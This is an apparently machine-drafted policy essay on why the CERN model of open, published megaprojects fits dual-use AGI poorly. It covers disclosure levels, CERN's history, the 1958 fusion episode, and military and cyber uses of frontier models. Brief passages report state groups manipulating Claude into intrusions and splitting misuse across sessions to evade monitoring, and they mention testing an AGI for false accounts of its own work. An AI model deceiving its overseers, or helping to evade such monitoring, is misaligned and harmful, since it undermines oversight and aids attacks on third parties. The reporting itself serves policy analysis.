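# Where the open science megaproject analogy fails for dual-use AGI

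## Open science megaprojects and the proposals to build AGI in the same way

An open science megaproject is a very large research project that governments authorize and pay for, and that publishes its results. The usual example is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Since 2017 a growing number of researchers, campaigners and politicians have called for a "CERN for AI". Some of them want the public to build the most advanced artificial intelligence openly, rather than leave it to private firms or a secret government program. Whether CERN is a suitable model for this depends on what the project would make and what it would publish.

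The most ambitious version would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions vary a little. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) define AGI as AI that can perform most cognitive tasks as proficiently as the most competent humans. They note that many experts now expect AGI within a decade and that a few believe it has already arrived.

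Today's AI models are neural networks, very large mathematical functions whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model's outputs come close to what the developer wants. The resulting numbers, called model weights, fit in a file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run and alter the model without the developer's permission. Training methods are the algorithms, data recipes and engineering knowledge used to produce the weights. A laboratory that has the methods but not the weights must still pay for its own training, and the main expense is compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) projects that the cost of the leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028. Such a run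 produces a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at the time.

AGI would also be dual-use, meaning it could be used for both civilian and military or otherwise harmful purposes. Most dual-use technologies require further work to turn the peaceful product into a weapon, but a hospital and an army could use the same AGI model file.

### Megaprojects and classified programs

Twelve European states set up CERN in 1954 to share the cost of particle accelerators that none of them could afford alone. The Human Genome Project, an international effort that ran from 1990 to 2003, sequenced human DNA and put the results in public databases. ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in France, has seven members, including the United States, China and Russia, so geopolitical rivals can evidently share a research facility.

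The analogy between these projects and AI rests on cost. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) bases it on fixed capital costs. A cluster of AI chips, like an accelerator, is a specialized instrument that universities and some countries cannot afford. Pierre Baldi, of the University of California, Irvine, makes the same point about academic research. Baldi estimates that groups of universities sharing machines worth $10 million to $100 million would fall short of the necessary scale by a factor of at least a hundred, and therefore proposes CERN's Large Hadron Collider and NASA's Webb telescope as models. An essay from the London policy institute Chatham House notes that the collider took more than 10,000 scientists and engineers over a decade, whereas a computing cluster is modular and can grow much faster. A private firm, however, can add chips just as quickly.

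The opposite of an open megaproject is a classified program, a government project whose work, and sometimes existence, is secret by law. The standard example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues cite this proposal as a sign that many in Washington already believe there is a race. A third model is commercial. Researchers at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, have discussed treating AGI as infrastructure, along the lines of the international satellite consortium Intelsat.

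### The openly published version

LAION, a German association known for the free dataset behind several image generators, stated the open version most plainly. In March 2023, shortly after an open letter called for a moratorium on AI research, its *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research* (Schuhmann, Nguyen et al., 2023) called instead for an international supercomputing facility with at least 100,000 accelerators, the specialized chips used to train and run AI models. A coalition of willing countries, with the EU, the US, Britain, Canada and Australia at its core, would fund the facility. Experts from the research community would operate it, and democratically elected institutions in the member countries would oversee it.

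The facility's models would be open source, and researchers would also get the training data. They could then find out what a model had learned and from what, which they cannot do when a firm only lets them query the model on its servers. Small companies and public agencies could adapt the models and keep control of the weights. Schuhmann and colleagues objected that under a moratorium, firms and states would carry on "in the dark" while public researchers lost the means to check their work. Open Future's *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023) distinguishes two senses of democratization in the proposal: elected institutions supervise the development, and everyone receives the technology.

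According to Abecassis and colleagues, the six G7 countries other than the United States together had AI compute equal to about 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in October 2025, while the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000. This suggests that LAION asked for about as much compute as those six countries later had together, although the comparison is rough because the petition did not specify H100s. The number was not fanciful, since the European Union's planned "gigafactories" are to hold more than 100,000 AI chips each.

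The petition discusses models such as GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, and never mentions AGI, so anyone who cites it in favor of publishing AGI is extending it to a far more powerful system. Schuhmann and colleagues also wanted recognized experts to handle high-risk developments out of public view, in safety laboratories with graded security levels like those of biological research, and then publish what they had learned about safety. They gave no rule for deciding which models belong in such a laboratory and which belong on the internet. That omission was perhaps tolerable for the models of 2023, but making this decision is most of the problem with AGI.

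Open public models exist on a small scale. *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, by Taylor and Tan, describes Apertus, an open-source language model built in Switzerland. A coalition of laboratories and cloud providers offers it free on pooled computers from Norway to Australia.

### What else "CERN for AI" can mean

Most people who use the phrase "CERN for AI" are not asking for the facility LAION proposed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus floated the idea at a United Nations summit in Geneva in 2017, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. He was then thinking of medicine. *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance of AI* (Marcus, 2023) applies the same reasoning to AI safety, arguing that some problems are too complex for a single laboratory and offer large firms too little financial incentive.

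The Chatham House essay also focuses on safety research, and makes the case for an institute that would study frontier models without necessarily building any. The institute would need its own computing clusters and privileged access to the firms' models and training data. It would depend on what the firms chose to show it, unless the law required them to cooperate.

Other proposals would put frontier AI development under joint control. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a scheme in which a single facility would carry out the world's frontier training runs, and a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would supervise how the facility's models reached the participants. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, proposes a civilian coalition of companies and countries that would eventually lead the field and would keep its model weights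 under the tightest security available rather than release them publicly.

In Brussels, "CERN for AI" usually refers to industrial policy. *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, proposes spending €30–35 billion over three years on a European institution that would make the continent less reliant on foreign firms. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, their think tank expects part of the research to earn money through commercial use. Abecassis and colleagues want a partnership of mid-sized "bridge powers" that could build frontier models without the United States or China. They cite as precedents CERN and Airbus, a successful multinational venture that does not publish its designs.

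The European Commission has applied the label to its own plans for supercomputers and research funding. In early 2026 Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, objected that these plans have nothing of CERN in them. They listed six features behind CERN's success:

1. a founding treaty;
2. independence from industry and from any single government;
3. a governing council that seats both scientists and politicians;
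4. stable long-term funding;
5. a single physical site;
6. a steady exchange of people with the member states.

In this list, two of the most persistent advocates of a CERN for AI describe the model in full without mentioning publication of results, the feature on which the open version depends.

The newest proposal even presents confidentiality as an advantage. In September 2026, the mathematician Dimitris Koukoulopoulos responded to OpenAI's announcement that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (Koukoulopoulos, 2026) calls for publicly funded frontier AI that any academic can use, because the strongest systems are now available only to people whom the companies employ or select. Access would be open, but the system would have to strictly protect researchers' prompts and drafts, which contain unpublished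 ideas.

Darryl Wright complained in 2023 that it was often unclear whether proposals for a "CERN for AI" aimed at safety or at more capable AI. Knowing that someone supports such a project also gives us almost no idea what they would publish.

### The case for openness

One argument for building AGI this way rests on consent. Brundage argues that superhuman AI would affect everyone and might threaten everyone, and that people who bear a risk are owed a share in the benefits. He concludes that the most dangerous systems should be developed by a project that answers to all of humanity, not by a company pursuing profit or a government pursuing its national interest. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* makes the milder claim that an international project faces fewer doubts about its legitimacy, especially if its members are democratically accountable and come from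 every region. Consent also requires openness, because voters cannot approve a project they have never heard of or weigh a danger when the evidence is secret. Legislatures do approve secret budgets on behalf of their own voters, but they cannot consent for people in other countries, whom an AGI accident would also affect.

Another argument for openness is that outsiders who can examine a model, its data and the tests it has passed may catch problems that insiders missed or preferred not to report. Developers have reasons to think well of their own systems, and competing firms have reasons to hurry. Brundage, who would keep the weights secret, nonetheless warns that an overly secretive project would lose outside technical criticism and alarm its competitors into going faster.

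The argument for sharing the benefits has a stronger basis than generosity because frontier models learn from text, images and code that an enormous number of people produced. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* records the view that humanity deserves a share of the proceeds because it created this "data commons". Open models would deliver that share directly, since a clinic or a small firm could run one without paying for a license.

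The last argument, about power, is probably the hardest to answer. Whoever controls the only AGI can overcharge the people who depend on it, read what they send it, or cut them off. Abecassis and colleagues fear this for countries that rent their AI from abroad. A public project does not remove the danger. In the worst case, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, centralizing AI in a single organization could help an oppressive government monopolize it. Publishing the AGI offers protection that no charter can match, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have already copied. But the protection is incomplete, because someone with a million chips can still run far more copies than someone with ten.

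Of these arguments, only the worry about power leads more or less directly to releasing the model. Consent requires that people know about the project and how it makes decisions. Scrutiny requires evidence about safety, and sometimes a chance to test the model. The project could spread many of the benefits by offering paid or free use through its own servers.

### Five levels of disclosure

"Open" and "closed" are therefore too coarse. A project to build AGI can make five things public, each separately from the rest:

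1. Its existence and mandate. The member states announce that they are training an AGI, say where, and publish the treaty that limits it to civilian use.
2. Its rules, budget and decisions. The governing council publishes the vote that approved a training run ten times larger than the last, with the cost and the dissenting opinions.
3. Its safety findings. Testers report how often the AGI gave false accounts of its own work, and how they found out.
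4. Its training methods. Engineers release the code and the data recipe with which another laboratory could train a comparable AGI.
5. Its model weights. The project posts the finished AGI as a file that anyone may download, which makes it an open-weight model.

A project can adopt the kinds of openness on this list in any order. Several companies publish weights while saying little about their training data or internal decisions, and a public project could disclose its data and decisions while withholding its weights. It could also offer structured access, which lets outsiders use or test a model on set conditions without receiving its weights. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* mentions this option, as well as giving the weights to licensed bodies in each member country or publishing them later, perhaps once better models have overtaken the old one and the risk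 looks low.

An objection to openness at one level need not apply to the others. If terrorists could strip the safeguards from a downloaded AGI and use it to design a pathogen, that is a strong reason to withhold the weights, but no reason to hide the budget. If the worry is that a rival state would copy a new training algorithm, the methods need protection, but the council can still publish its votes. The same limits apply to arguments for openness. The public's claim to know that an AGI project exists, and who runs it, does not by itself justify letting the public download the AGI.

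Publishable information cannot be separated completely from secret methods. A detailed budget shows roughly how much compute a training run used, and a full report on a failed safeguard may include instructions for defeating it. A project that meant to publish its safety findings but keep its methods secret would need people to decide which sentences of each document to release.

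## Why CERN could publish everything

CERN has little need for people who decide which sentences to release. Its founding states signed its treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1960), in Paris in 1953. Article II limits the laboratory to nuclear research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character", requires it to have "no concern with work for military requirements", and says its results must be "published or otherwise made generally available". The ban on military work made it much easier for governments to promise to publish everything, because it ruled out work they would want to hide.

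The duty to publish binds only the laboratory. Article III lets any member state withhold information if it thinks sharing it would harm its security, so Britain could belong to CERN while secretly developing a hydrogen bomb. The Convention also strictly limits what the laboratory may do. It names two accelerators and their approximate energies, and it requires a two-thirds majority of the member states for any additional program. The council must publish an annual report and audited accounts.

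### Accelerators instead of reactors

The historian John Krige points out in Physics Today (2004) that in the late 1940s high-energy physics had not yet separated from the rest of nuclear research. Governments still associated physics with reactors, bombs and state secrets. In June 1950 Isidor Rabi, an American Nobel laureate, proposed at a UNESCO meeting in Florence that European countries jointly fund research centers. Rabi's model was Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, which was about to have both a particle accelerator and a nuclear reactor. Many Europeans assumed they would get both too.

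Rabi wanted the shared laboratory to have an accelerator but no reactor. An accelerator speeds up particles so that physicists can study their collisions, whereas a reactor is a step toward atomic power and can make material for bombs. Rabi repeatedly argued that a shared reactor would ruin the collaboration, because each country would put its national interest, and its own nuclear dealings with Washington, ahead of the common laboratory. The equipment had to help rebuild European physics without directly adding to any member's industrial or military strength. Krige writes in *CERN's early history revisited* that the French were promoting a laboratory with a reactor, which would have had to exclude West Germany, and that Rabi wanted to signal that the United States would not look favorably on it.

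The European founders reasoned in much the same way, according to *CERN*, an essay on the history site Shells and Pebbles. They judged nuclear energy research too sensitive for governments to share, so they chose to build the world's largest accelerator, which had little or no direct military use.

François de Rose, a French diplomat who helped found CERN and later became president of its council, remembered openness as a goal in its own right. In *Origins* (de Rose, 2014), he recalled that military secrecy after Hiroshima had cut research centers off from one another, and that the founders wanted to restore free communication. This dislike of secrecy explains why they wanted the publication clause. It is compatible with the historians' account, in which governments could accept the clause because of the choice of accelerators.

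### What made full publication stable

A government can undermine an agreement to publish in several ways. It can hold back results, leave to build a machine of its own, or refuse to pay and simply read the papers. At CERN, four conditions made these options unattractive:

1. Withholding a result gives no direct advantage to whoever withholds it.
2. The machine costs more than any one member will pay.
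3. Nobody can reproduce the machine by reading a paper.
4. Members gain mainly by taking part, which publication does not give away.

A state that learned of a new particle a year before everyone else could not build or sell anything with the knowledge. Its physicists would lose the credit if someone else published first, so self-interest gave them a reason to publish. Fundamental physics does sometimes lead to weapons. In 1952 the director of the US National Science Foundation, Alan Waterman, told a government commission that the United States had perfected radar, the atomic bomb and jet aircraft on the basis of discoveries made abroad. But the benefit went to the country with the industry to apply the discoveries, so an open laboratory in Europe suited Washington very well, and the laboratory could not have obtained that benefit through secrecy. Krige's article in Physics Today also cites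 a 1950 State Department report, from a panel that included Rabi, which identified applying science as America's strength.

The World Wide Web looks like an exception, since it came out of CERN and proved enormously valuable, but CERN gave it away before its value was clear. In 1993 the laboratory gave up all intellectual property rights in the web's basic software, and its memo referred modestly to common standards in networking. CERN Courier's *CERN's ultimate act of openness* (2019) traces that decision to the culture that grew out of Article II, and suggests that CERN would do the same again knowing what the web became. Perhaps it would, but the 1993 decision tells us little about whether member states would let a laboratory publish something they already knew to be worth a fortune.

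The expense of the machine kept members from leaving. Under the Convention, each state pays in proportion to its national income, up to a maximum of 25 percent of the cost of the basic program. Even the richest member therefore got the use of the whole laboratory for a quarter of the cost or less, and would have lost that bargain by leaving. But whether the expense deters a government also depends on how much it values the machine. In the same years, European states were paying for their own reactors, and Britain for a hydrogen bomb. If an accelerator had promised comparable power, at least one of them would probably have paid for its own.

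Publication also did not give readers the means to repeat CERN's experiments. A CERN paper reports what happened in a collision and may describe the magnets and detectors in full, but repeating the experiment still takes an accelerator and people who know how to run it. Physicists in the Soviet bloc could read CERN's papers but still needed their own machines, at the institute the bloc set up at Dubna. Even experts could not be sure that a design would work until they had built it. For its main accelerator, CERN chose a new way of focusing the beam. According to Hübner, who has written on CERN's accelerators, John Adams, the British engineer who built the machine, called this an "adventurous high-risk high-gain course of action". CERN has nothing that corresponds to model weights, one of the levels of disclosure that an AGI project must consider, because its nearest equivalent, the accelerator,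 cannot be downloaded.

States paid for CERN even though they could read its results for free, because it gave its members things that are not in the papers. It trained their scientists and lent instruments to their laboratories. Shells and Pebbles describes how, from the early 1960s, it also helped countries with no university group in the field to build one. Under the Convention, a member has no right to join an activity that it has not helped to pay for. Britain already led Europe in accelerator technology, but according to Hübner, the new focusing design helped persuade it to join because the design put CERN level with the Americans. CERN also admits scientists from non-member countries, but it can withdraw their access, as it did when it ended its cooperation with Russia, although Russian physicists can still read everything CERN publishes.

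### The fusion study group of 1958

In 1958 CERN considered taking up controlled nuclear fusion, an early test of how its members would behave when these conditions were weaker. Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy, as happens in the sun and in a hydrogen bomb. To make electricity this way, engineers must heat a plasma, a gas of charged particles, to more than a hundred million degrees and keep it stable. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had worked on the problem in secret since the early 1950s, alongside their weapons programs, and that year they released much of this work for a United Nations conference in Geneva.

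*Fusion divided* (Hof, 2025) uses archival records to reconstruct what followed. CERN's main accelerator would be running within two years, and the managers there were afraid of losing the engineers who had built it. Fusion needed similar skills, since accelerators and fusion machines both control charged particles with magnetic fields. Adams and the director general, Cornelis Bakker, therefore planned a joint study group with Euratom, the atomic energy community that France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries had just founded. Euratom would pay two-thirds of the cost, and the group could recommend a new European fusion center.

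CERN's scientific advisers discussed the plan in May 1958. Werner Heisenberg, for Germany, warned that plasma physics would require an expensive new machine. Patrick Blackett, for Britain, objected that fusion went beyond the laboratory's basic-research remit and could lead to patent problems. A laboratory that must publish everything would struggle to handle inventions that its members want to own. Bakker replied that no cooperation should change "CERN's policy of being a completely open institute". The committee's chairman, Edoardo Amaldi, then suggested leaving practical applications out of the study, as the founders had done to keep the laboratory open. The advisers agreed to the study on that basis.

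When CERN's council met on June 20, the states outside Euratom blocked the proposal. Bakker had already drafted a press release and had to tell Euratom to wait. Donald Fry, for Britain, wanted only an informal survey. The Swiss, the Greeks and the Scandinavians proposed an amendment stating that the plan did not commit states outside Euratom.

Britain, Switzerland and Sweden had different motives. Britain had tested its first thermonuclear weapon the year before and was well ahead of the rest of Western Europe in fusion. *The Origins of Euratom's Research on Controlled Thermonuclear Fusion* (Curli, 2022) reports that Britain did not want to be drawn by CERN into a European program, to open its privileged arrangements with the United States to others, or to work with partners who were far behind it. Britain also disliked Euratom, and would accept a study group only if Euratom had no part in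 running it. Switzerland and Sweden, both neutral, feared that the public would associate CERN with the hydrogen bomb.

On June 27 the council adopted a British compromise. CERN would set up its own group to review the state of the field, but the group would do no research and make no binding recommendations. Euratom could send observers. A few days later H. L. Verry, an adviser to the British delegation, admitted in a confidential note that others might see its conduct as "sabotage" of what the French and Italians wanted. That same week Britain and the United States signed a defense agreement that restored their nuclear collaboration.

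The group met three times between September 1958 and March 1959. At the second meeting Adams said that the ultimate goal was to produce energy, and that governments were less willing to pay for plasma physics alone. This was a problem for Amaldi's solution, because the applications that made fusion hard to share were also the reason for funding it. The group's report did not recommend a joint laboratory. Before the council discussed it in May 1959, CERN's management, now including Bakker, advised against entering a field of commercial and strategic significance. CERN soon wound down its own plasma work, and Adams left to direct Culham, Britain's new national fusion laboratory. The study group carried on until 1964 as an informal network, which Adams called "more or less a private club with no offices, no officers and no funds".

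The episode is an imperfect test of the four conditions, because the Geneva conference had shown that a fusion reactor was much further off than the newspapers had supposed. Fusion would also have competed with the next accelerator for money and staff. Hof nevertheless particularly emphasizes Britain's wish to protect its position as America's nuclear partner and its hopes of economic gain. The other conditions were also weak. Fusion experiments were still small enough for Britain, France, Italy and West Germany each to start or expand a program at home, and the British had more to teach than to learn.

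Yet Britain did not object to publishing. It kept Culham's work unclassified, partly so that the laboratory could hire foreign scientists and collaborate abroad, and its physicists exchanged reports with the rest of Europe through Adams's network. But it refused a common laboratory, where people from other countries would have picked up British expertise by working alongside British scientists. This benefit of taking part had attracted members to CERN, but in fusion it made the leading member stay away.

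Rising costs eventually changed the British position. In 1970 the UK Atomic Energy Authority concluded that closer collaboration was becoming important because fusion now required very large equipment. Britain joined the European Community and Euratom in 1973, and in 1983 a shared European machine, the Joint European Torus, began operating at Culham. An expensive enough machine can therefore bring states together even in an applied field, although by then commercial fusion power was clearly not coming soon.

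### A dual-use field opened in part

The governments that declassified fusion in 1958 had something to gain from it. Secrecy had led their laboratories to duplicate one another's work with strikingly similar methods, and all of them were stuck on unstable plasma. Britain and the United States announced that openness should help make fusion a source of electricity, though this might still take many years, according to *Restrictions On Atomic Secrets Eased By Allies* (1958) in the New Zealand newspaper Press. Because practical use was so far off, the governments also risked little by sharing their research. At the Geneva conference, the Soviet delegates talked freely about fusion but said very little about all other nuclear matters. An Italian official there, whose report Curli cites, thought they were so open about fusion because it was still at a "university stage".

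Even in fusion, governments opened only one branch. They released research on magnetic confinement, in which strong magnetic fields hold the plasma in place. The other main approach, inertial confinement, uses lasers or particle beams to compress a small amount of fuel so quickly that it fuses before it can fly apart. This is much closer to the physics of a thermonuclear weapon, and governments kept it secret as it developed. Hof notes that scientists developed inertial confinement only after 1960, so the division was less deliberate in 1958 than it may seem.

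By 1970 the United States had made this division a written rule. The Atomic Energy Commission's classification bulletin *Lasers and their Applications* (1970) treated the confinement of plasma solely by electromagnetic fields as unclassified and inertial compression as secret. Some cases were borderline, such as heating an isolated piece of material with a focused beam, which might not be classified. But an official could usually apply the rule by asking what squeezed the plasma, without guessing what the physicist intended to do with the results.

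The rule lasted for decades and did science some harm. Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994) reports that the US Department of Energy decided only in December 1993 to declassify parts of its inertial confinement work. By then, researchers in other countries had independently published many of the same results. Secrecy may have delayed their discoveries, and it prevented the American scientists from publishing first.

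Fusion is therefore a precedent for partly opening a dual-use field, and a more useful one for AGI than CERN's accelerators. But governments could open magnetic confinement because it was a different technique from the one that resembled a bomb, with its own machines and experts. To do the same, an AGI project would have to find a similar division within its own methods, but the same training run may produce both the civilian and the military capability.

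## Results with immediate military use

Article II of CERN's convention forbids the laboratory to work for armed forces, but it does not limit what anyone does with its results. An AGI project could adopt the same ban, hire no soldiers, take no money from a defense ministry, and publish a model that an army could download and use immediately, all without breaking the ban. The ban would still apply to the project's staff, but it would give governments a reason to let them publish only if the research had little military use, as at CERN.

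### From result to weapon

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938 and published the finding within weeks. The first atomic bomb exploded six and a half years later, after the United States had built huge plants to enrich uranium and produce plutonium. A country that wants a bomb today can read much of the physics, but it must still obtain the fissile material, which other countries can refuse to supply. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no equivalent bottleneck. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers reportedly move them on a large scale, and people can copy a trained model indefinitely.

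An army that wants to use a general model has to connect it to military data, install it on a secure network and train people to use it. A bank has to do much the same. The army still needs its own satellites and missiles, which no model supplies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude, the company's general-purpose model, to write guidance software for a rocket. The group test-fired the rocket, apparently without success. A general model is quickest to put to military use where the military product is itself information, as in intelligence analysis, target selection and cyber operations.

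The AI Frontiers essay argues that AI is not a weapon and that its most common military uses will be things like decision support. That may be right, but armed forces now use decision support to help choose what to bomb. The essay also notes that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the strategic value of AI rises with its performance. Armed forces therefore have the most to gain from the newest and best models, which a frontier project would produce.

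### Frontier models in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that they struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, and 13,000 within a month. Maven is software from the American company Palantir that searches data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports for possible targets. In March the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gives it long-term status (*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, 2026).

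Maven runs on models that companies also sell for office work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (2026), Claude is among the AI tools that Maven uses to propose targets, rank them by strategic importance and suggest a weapon for each. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, notes that the same model can draft a marketing email. In a federal lawsuit over one of Elon Musk's data centers, the US government also acknowledged using Grok, the model from Musk's AI company, to enable strikes on Iran, according to Akram-Boshar (2026) in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran*.

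Reuters, in a report carried by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, could not determine how the military had used Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that the company did not know exactly either. This uncertainty matters most for the first-day strike at a girls' school in Minab, which killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor cites press reports, based on US officials, that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Amodei said that Anthropic's principle, under which a human makes the final decision, had been obeyed. The Next Web fairly objects that he could not know this without knowing how the military had used the model.

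Whatever Claude's part in that strike, a commercial product had quickly become part of a targeting system. It must have been adapted somewhat, since Anthropic has a substantial team for government customers, but none of these reports describes a model trained for war from the start.

It is less clear that the targeting software made the war more successful. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory, and the fighting was still going on in November. But governments keep technologies from enemies even without proof that they win wars.

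### Measurements of cyber ability

In cyber operations the tool and the target are both software, so putting a capable model to use takes even less work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measures their cyber ability by the longest tasks they can complete with 80 percent reliability. The length of a task is the time a human expert would need to do it. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which would mean nearly tripling each year. In February 2026 it shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which would mean a nearly sixfold increase each year. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then performed well above even the faster trend.

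GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4 percent of the institute's expert-level tasks, compared with 52.4 percent for GPT-5.4, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A newer version of Mythos was the first model to complete all of the institute's simulated attacks, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The institute warns that its trend line is neither a forecast nor a law.

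States already use AI models against real networks, which are harder to study than simulated ones. In 2025 Anthropic concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated Claude into trying to break into about 30 organizations (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic's 2026 misuse report describes an espionage group, apparently linked to the Russian state, whose AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it.

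Anthropic has also tested models on finding people from fragmentary information and on engineering weapons. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports that on some of these tasks, models could do what previously only scarce, highly trained experts could do.

### Why the clause does not reach the model

CERN enforces its ban by looking at people and institutions. The physicist John Ellis describes the practice in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays defending such rules. Talks with one possible partner ended early because its staff had mentioned their work on military lasers. CERN also rejected another institute that turned out to work on ballistic missiles. It does collaborate with some institutes that do military research, but only with their civilian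 groups, and only if a fence across the campus separates them from the military groups. Ellis admits that CERN can hardly check whether each of the roughly 12,000 outside scientists who do most of the work on its projects respects the rule.

These checks work because a group that designs missiles is visibly doing military research. An inspector can't get the same evidence from a training run. The same ability to read satellite images lets an agriculture ministry estimate a harvest and an army count tanks. A model that can find mistakes in code will help a hospital repair its systems and an intelligence agency break into them. Developers cannot remove the military use of such an ability without also removing the civilian use. The problem is most severe with AGI, because it could do an intelligence analyst's whole job.

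Whoever holds the model's weights decides how to use it after training. If the project publishes the weights, it can ban military use in the license, but an army could run the model on a secret network where no inspector would see it. If the project keeps the weights on its own servers, it can turn customers away, but it may not know who they are. During the war in which US forces used Claude against Iran, an Iran-linked group used Claude to try to target US naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*.

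### How governments respond to a useful result

A government that finds a military use for a general model is likely to restrict the whole model, because it cannot release a harmless part of it the way governments released a harmless branch of fusion research. The United States quickly imposed such a restriction in June 2026.

On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They share the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order covered the company's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for businesses,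 calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

For Anthropic this was a costly interruption of eighteen days. A similar order from the host country of an international AGI project would shut most of the scientists out of their own model. The order worked only because the model was on servers the company controlled. If the project plans to publish a model, a government that fears its military use has to intervene before the release. A firm promise to publish would therefore give governments a reason to demand the right to review every result first.

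European law poses a similar problem. In the collection on civil clauses, Agustín Sabio-Vera explains that a 2021 EU regulation requires institutions to control exports of sensitive technology, including transfers by email, cloud storage and international publication. The regulation exempts basic research and knowledge already in the public domain, although Sabio-Vera finds the definitions vague. CERN's physics easily fits the exemption, but a model that can do paid work in every industry would not obviously count as basic research.

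Classification would also deprive the project of some safety findings. If an army used the model on a secret network, the project could not report how often the model had proposed a wrong target, and might never find out. However, the UK institute publishes the cyber scores of named models, so summary results can evidently stay public even when governments consider the details dangerous.

The members are unlikely to promise in the founding treaty never to apply such controls to the project. CERN's members kept the right to withhold information for security reasons even in a field with little military use, and they would want at least as much protection for AGI.

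### Ways to keep the project civilian

One way to avoid this problem is to give up generality and build narrow scientific AI, such as models that predict plasma behavior or protein shape. Jürgen Scheffran, of Hamburg University, recommends in the civil clauses collection that researchers look for points where concrete parameters can separate civilian from military development, as they do in export controls. A narrow model's subject would be such a parameter, much as the confinement method was in fusion. If the subject were harmless, the project could publish everything, including the weights.

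But some sciences are themselves dual-use. Anthropic points out in its misuse report that the same biological knowledge can help develop a vaccine or a weapon. It gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, most of whose thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. The project would therefore have to close some subjects. A government that mainly wants open science should probably still choose this option, because it keeps the most openness. But someone else would then build AGI, and the worries about consent and power that led people to propose a public project would remain.

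A project that insists on building AGI could withhold the model weights and forbid military use by contract. Anthropic tried a milder version. According to Fortune (2026), it sold Claude to the Pentagon but ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use in all legal scenarios. The day before the attack on Iran, the Pentagon cancelled its $200 million contract with Anthropic and immediately signed a new one with OpenAI, according to Coda Story. President Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. The military still used it in the attack hours later, and Olson writes that removing it from the Pentagon's systems would take months.

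The contract gave Anthropic grounds to object in public and in court. By June a federal judge in California had blocked the Pentagon's attempt to cut ties, while an appeals court in Washington had declined to suspend the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company. But the contract did not let Anthropic see what the military was doing with the model. An international organization might have more bargaining power than a supplier, but its most important military customers would belong to governments on its own council.

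Monitoring works better against outsiders. Anthropic found and shut down six operations connected with conventional weapons in China, Russia and Yemen by watching its own servers. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic also found people linked to the governments of Mali, China and Iran using Claude for surveillance. These are only the cases Anthropic detected. The weapons developers had divided their work among many sessions to hide its purpose, and in a separate biology case the operator of a banned platform returned within days. The Yemeni group had already built simulation tools that could run without Claude. Even this partial protection depends on keeping the weights secret, so a project that relied on monitoring could not publish them.

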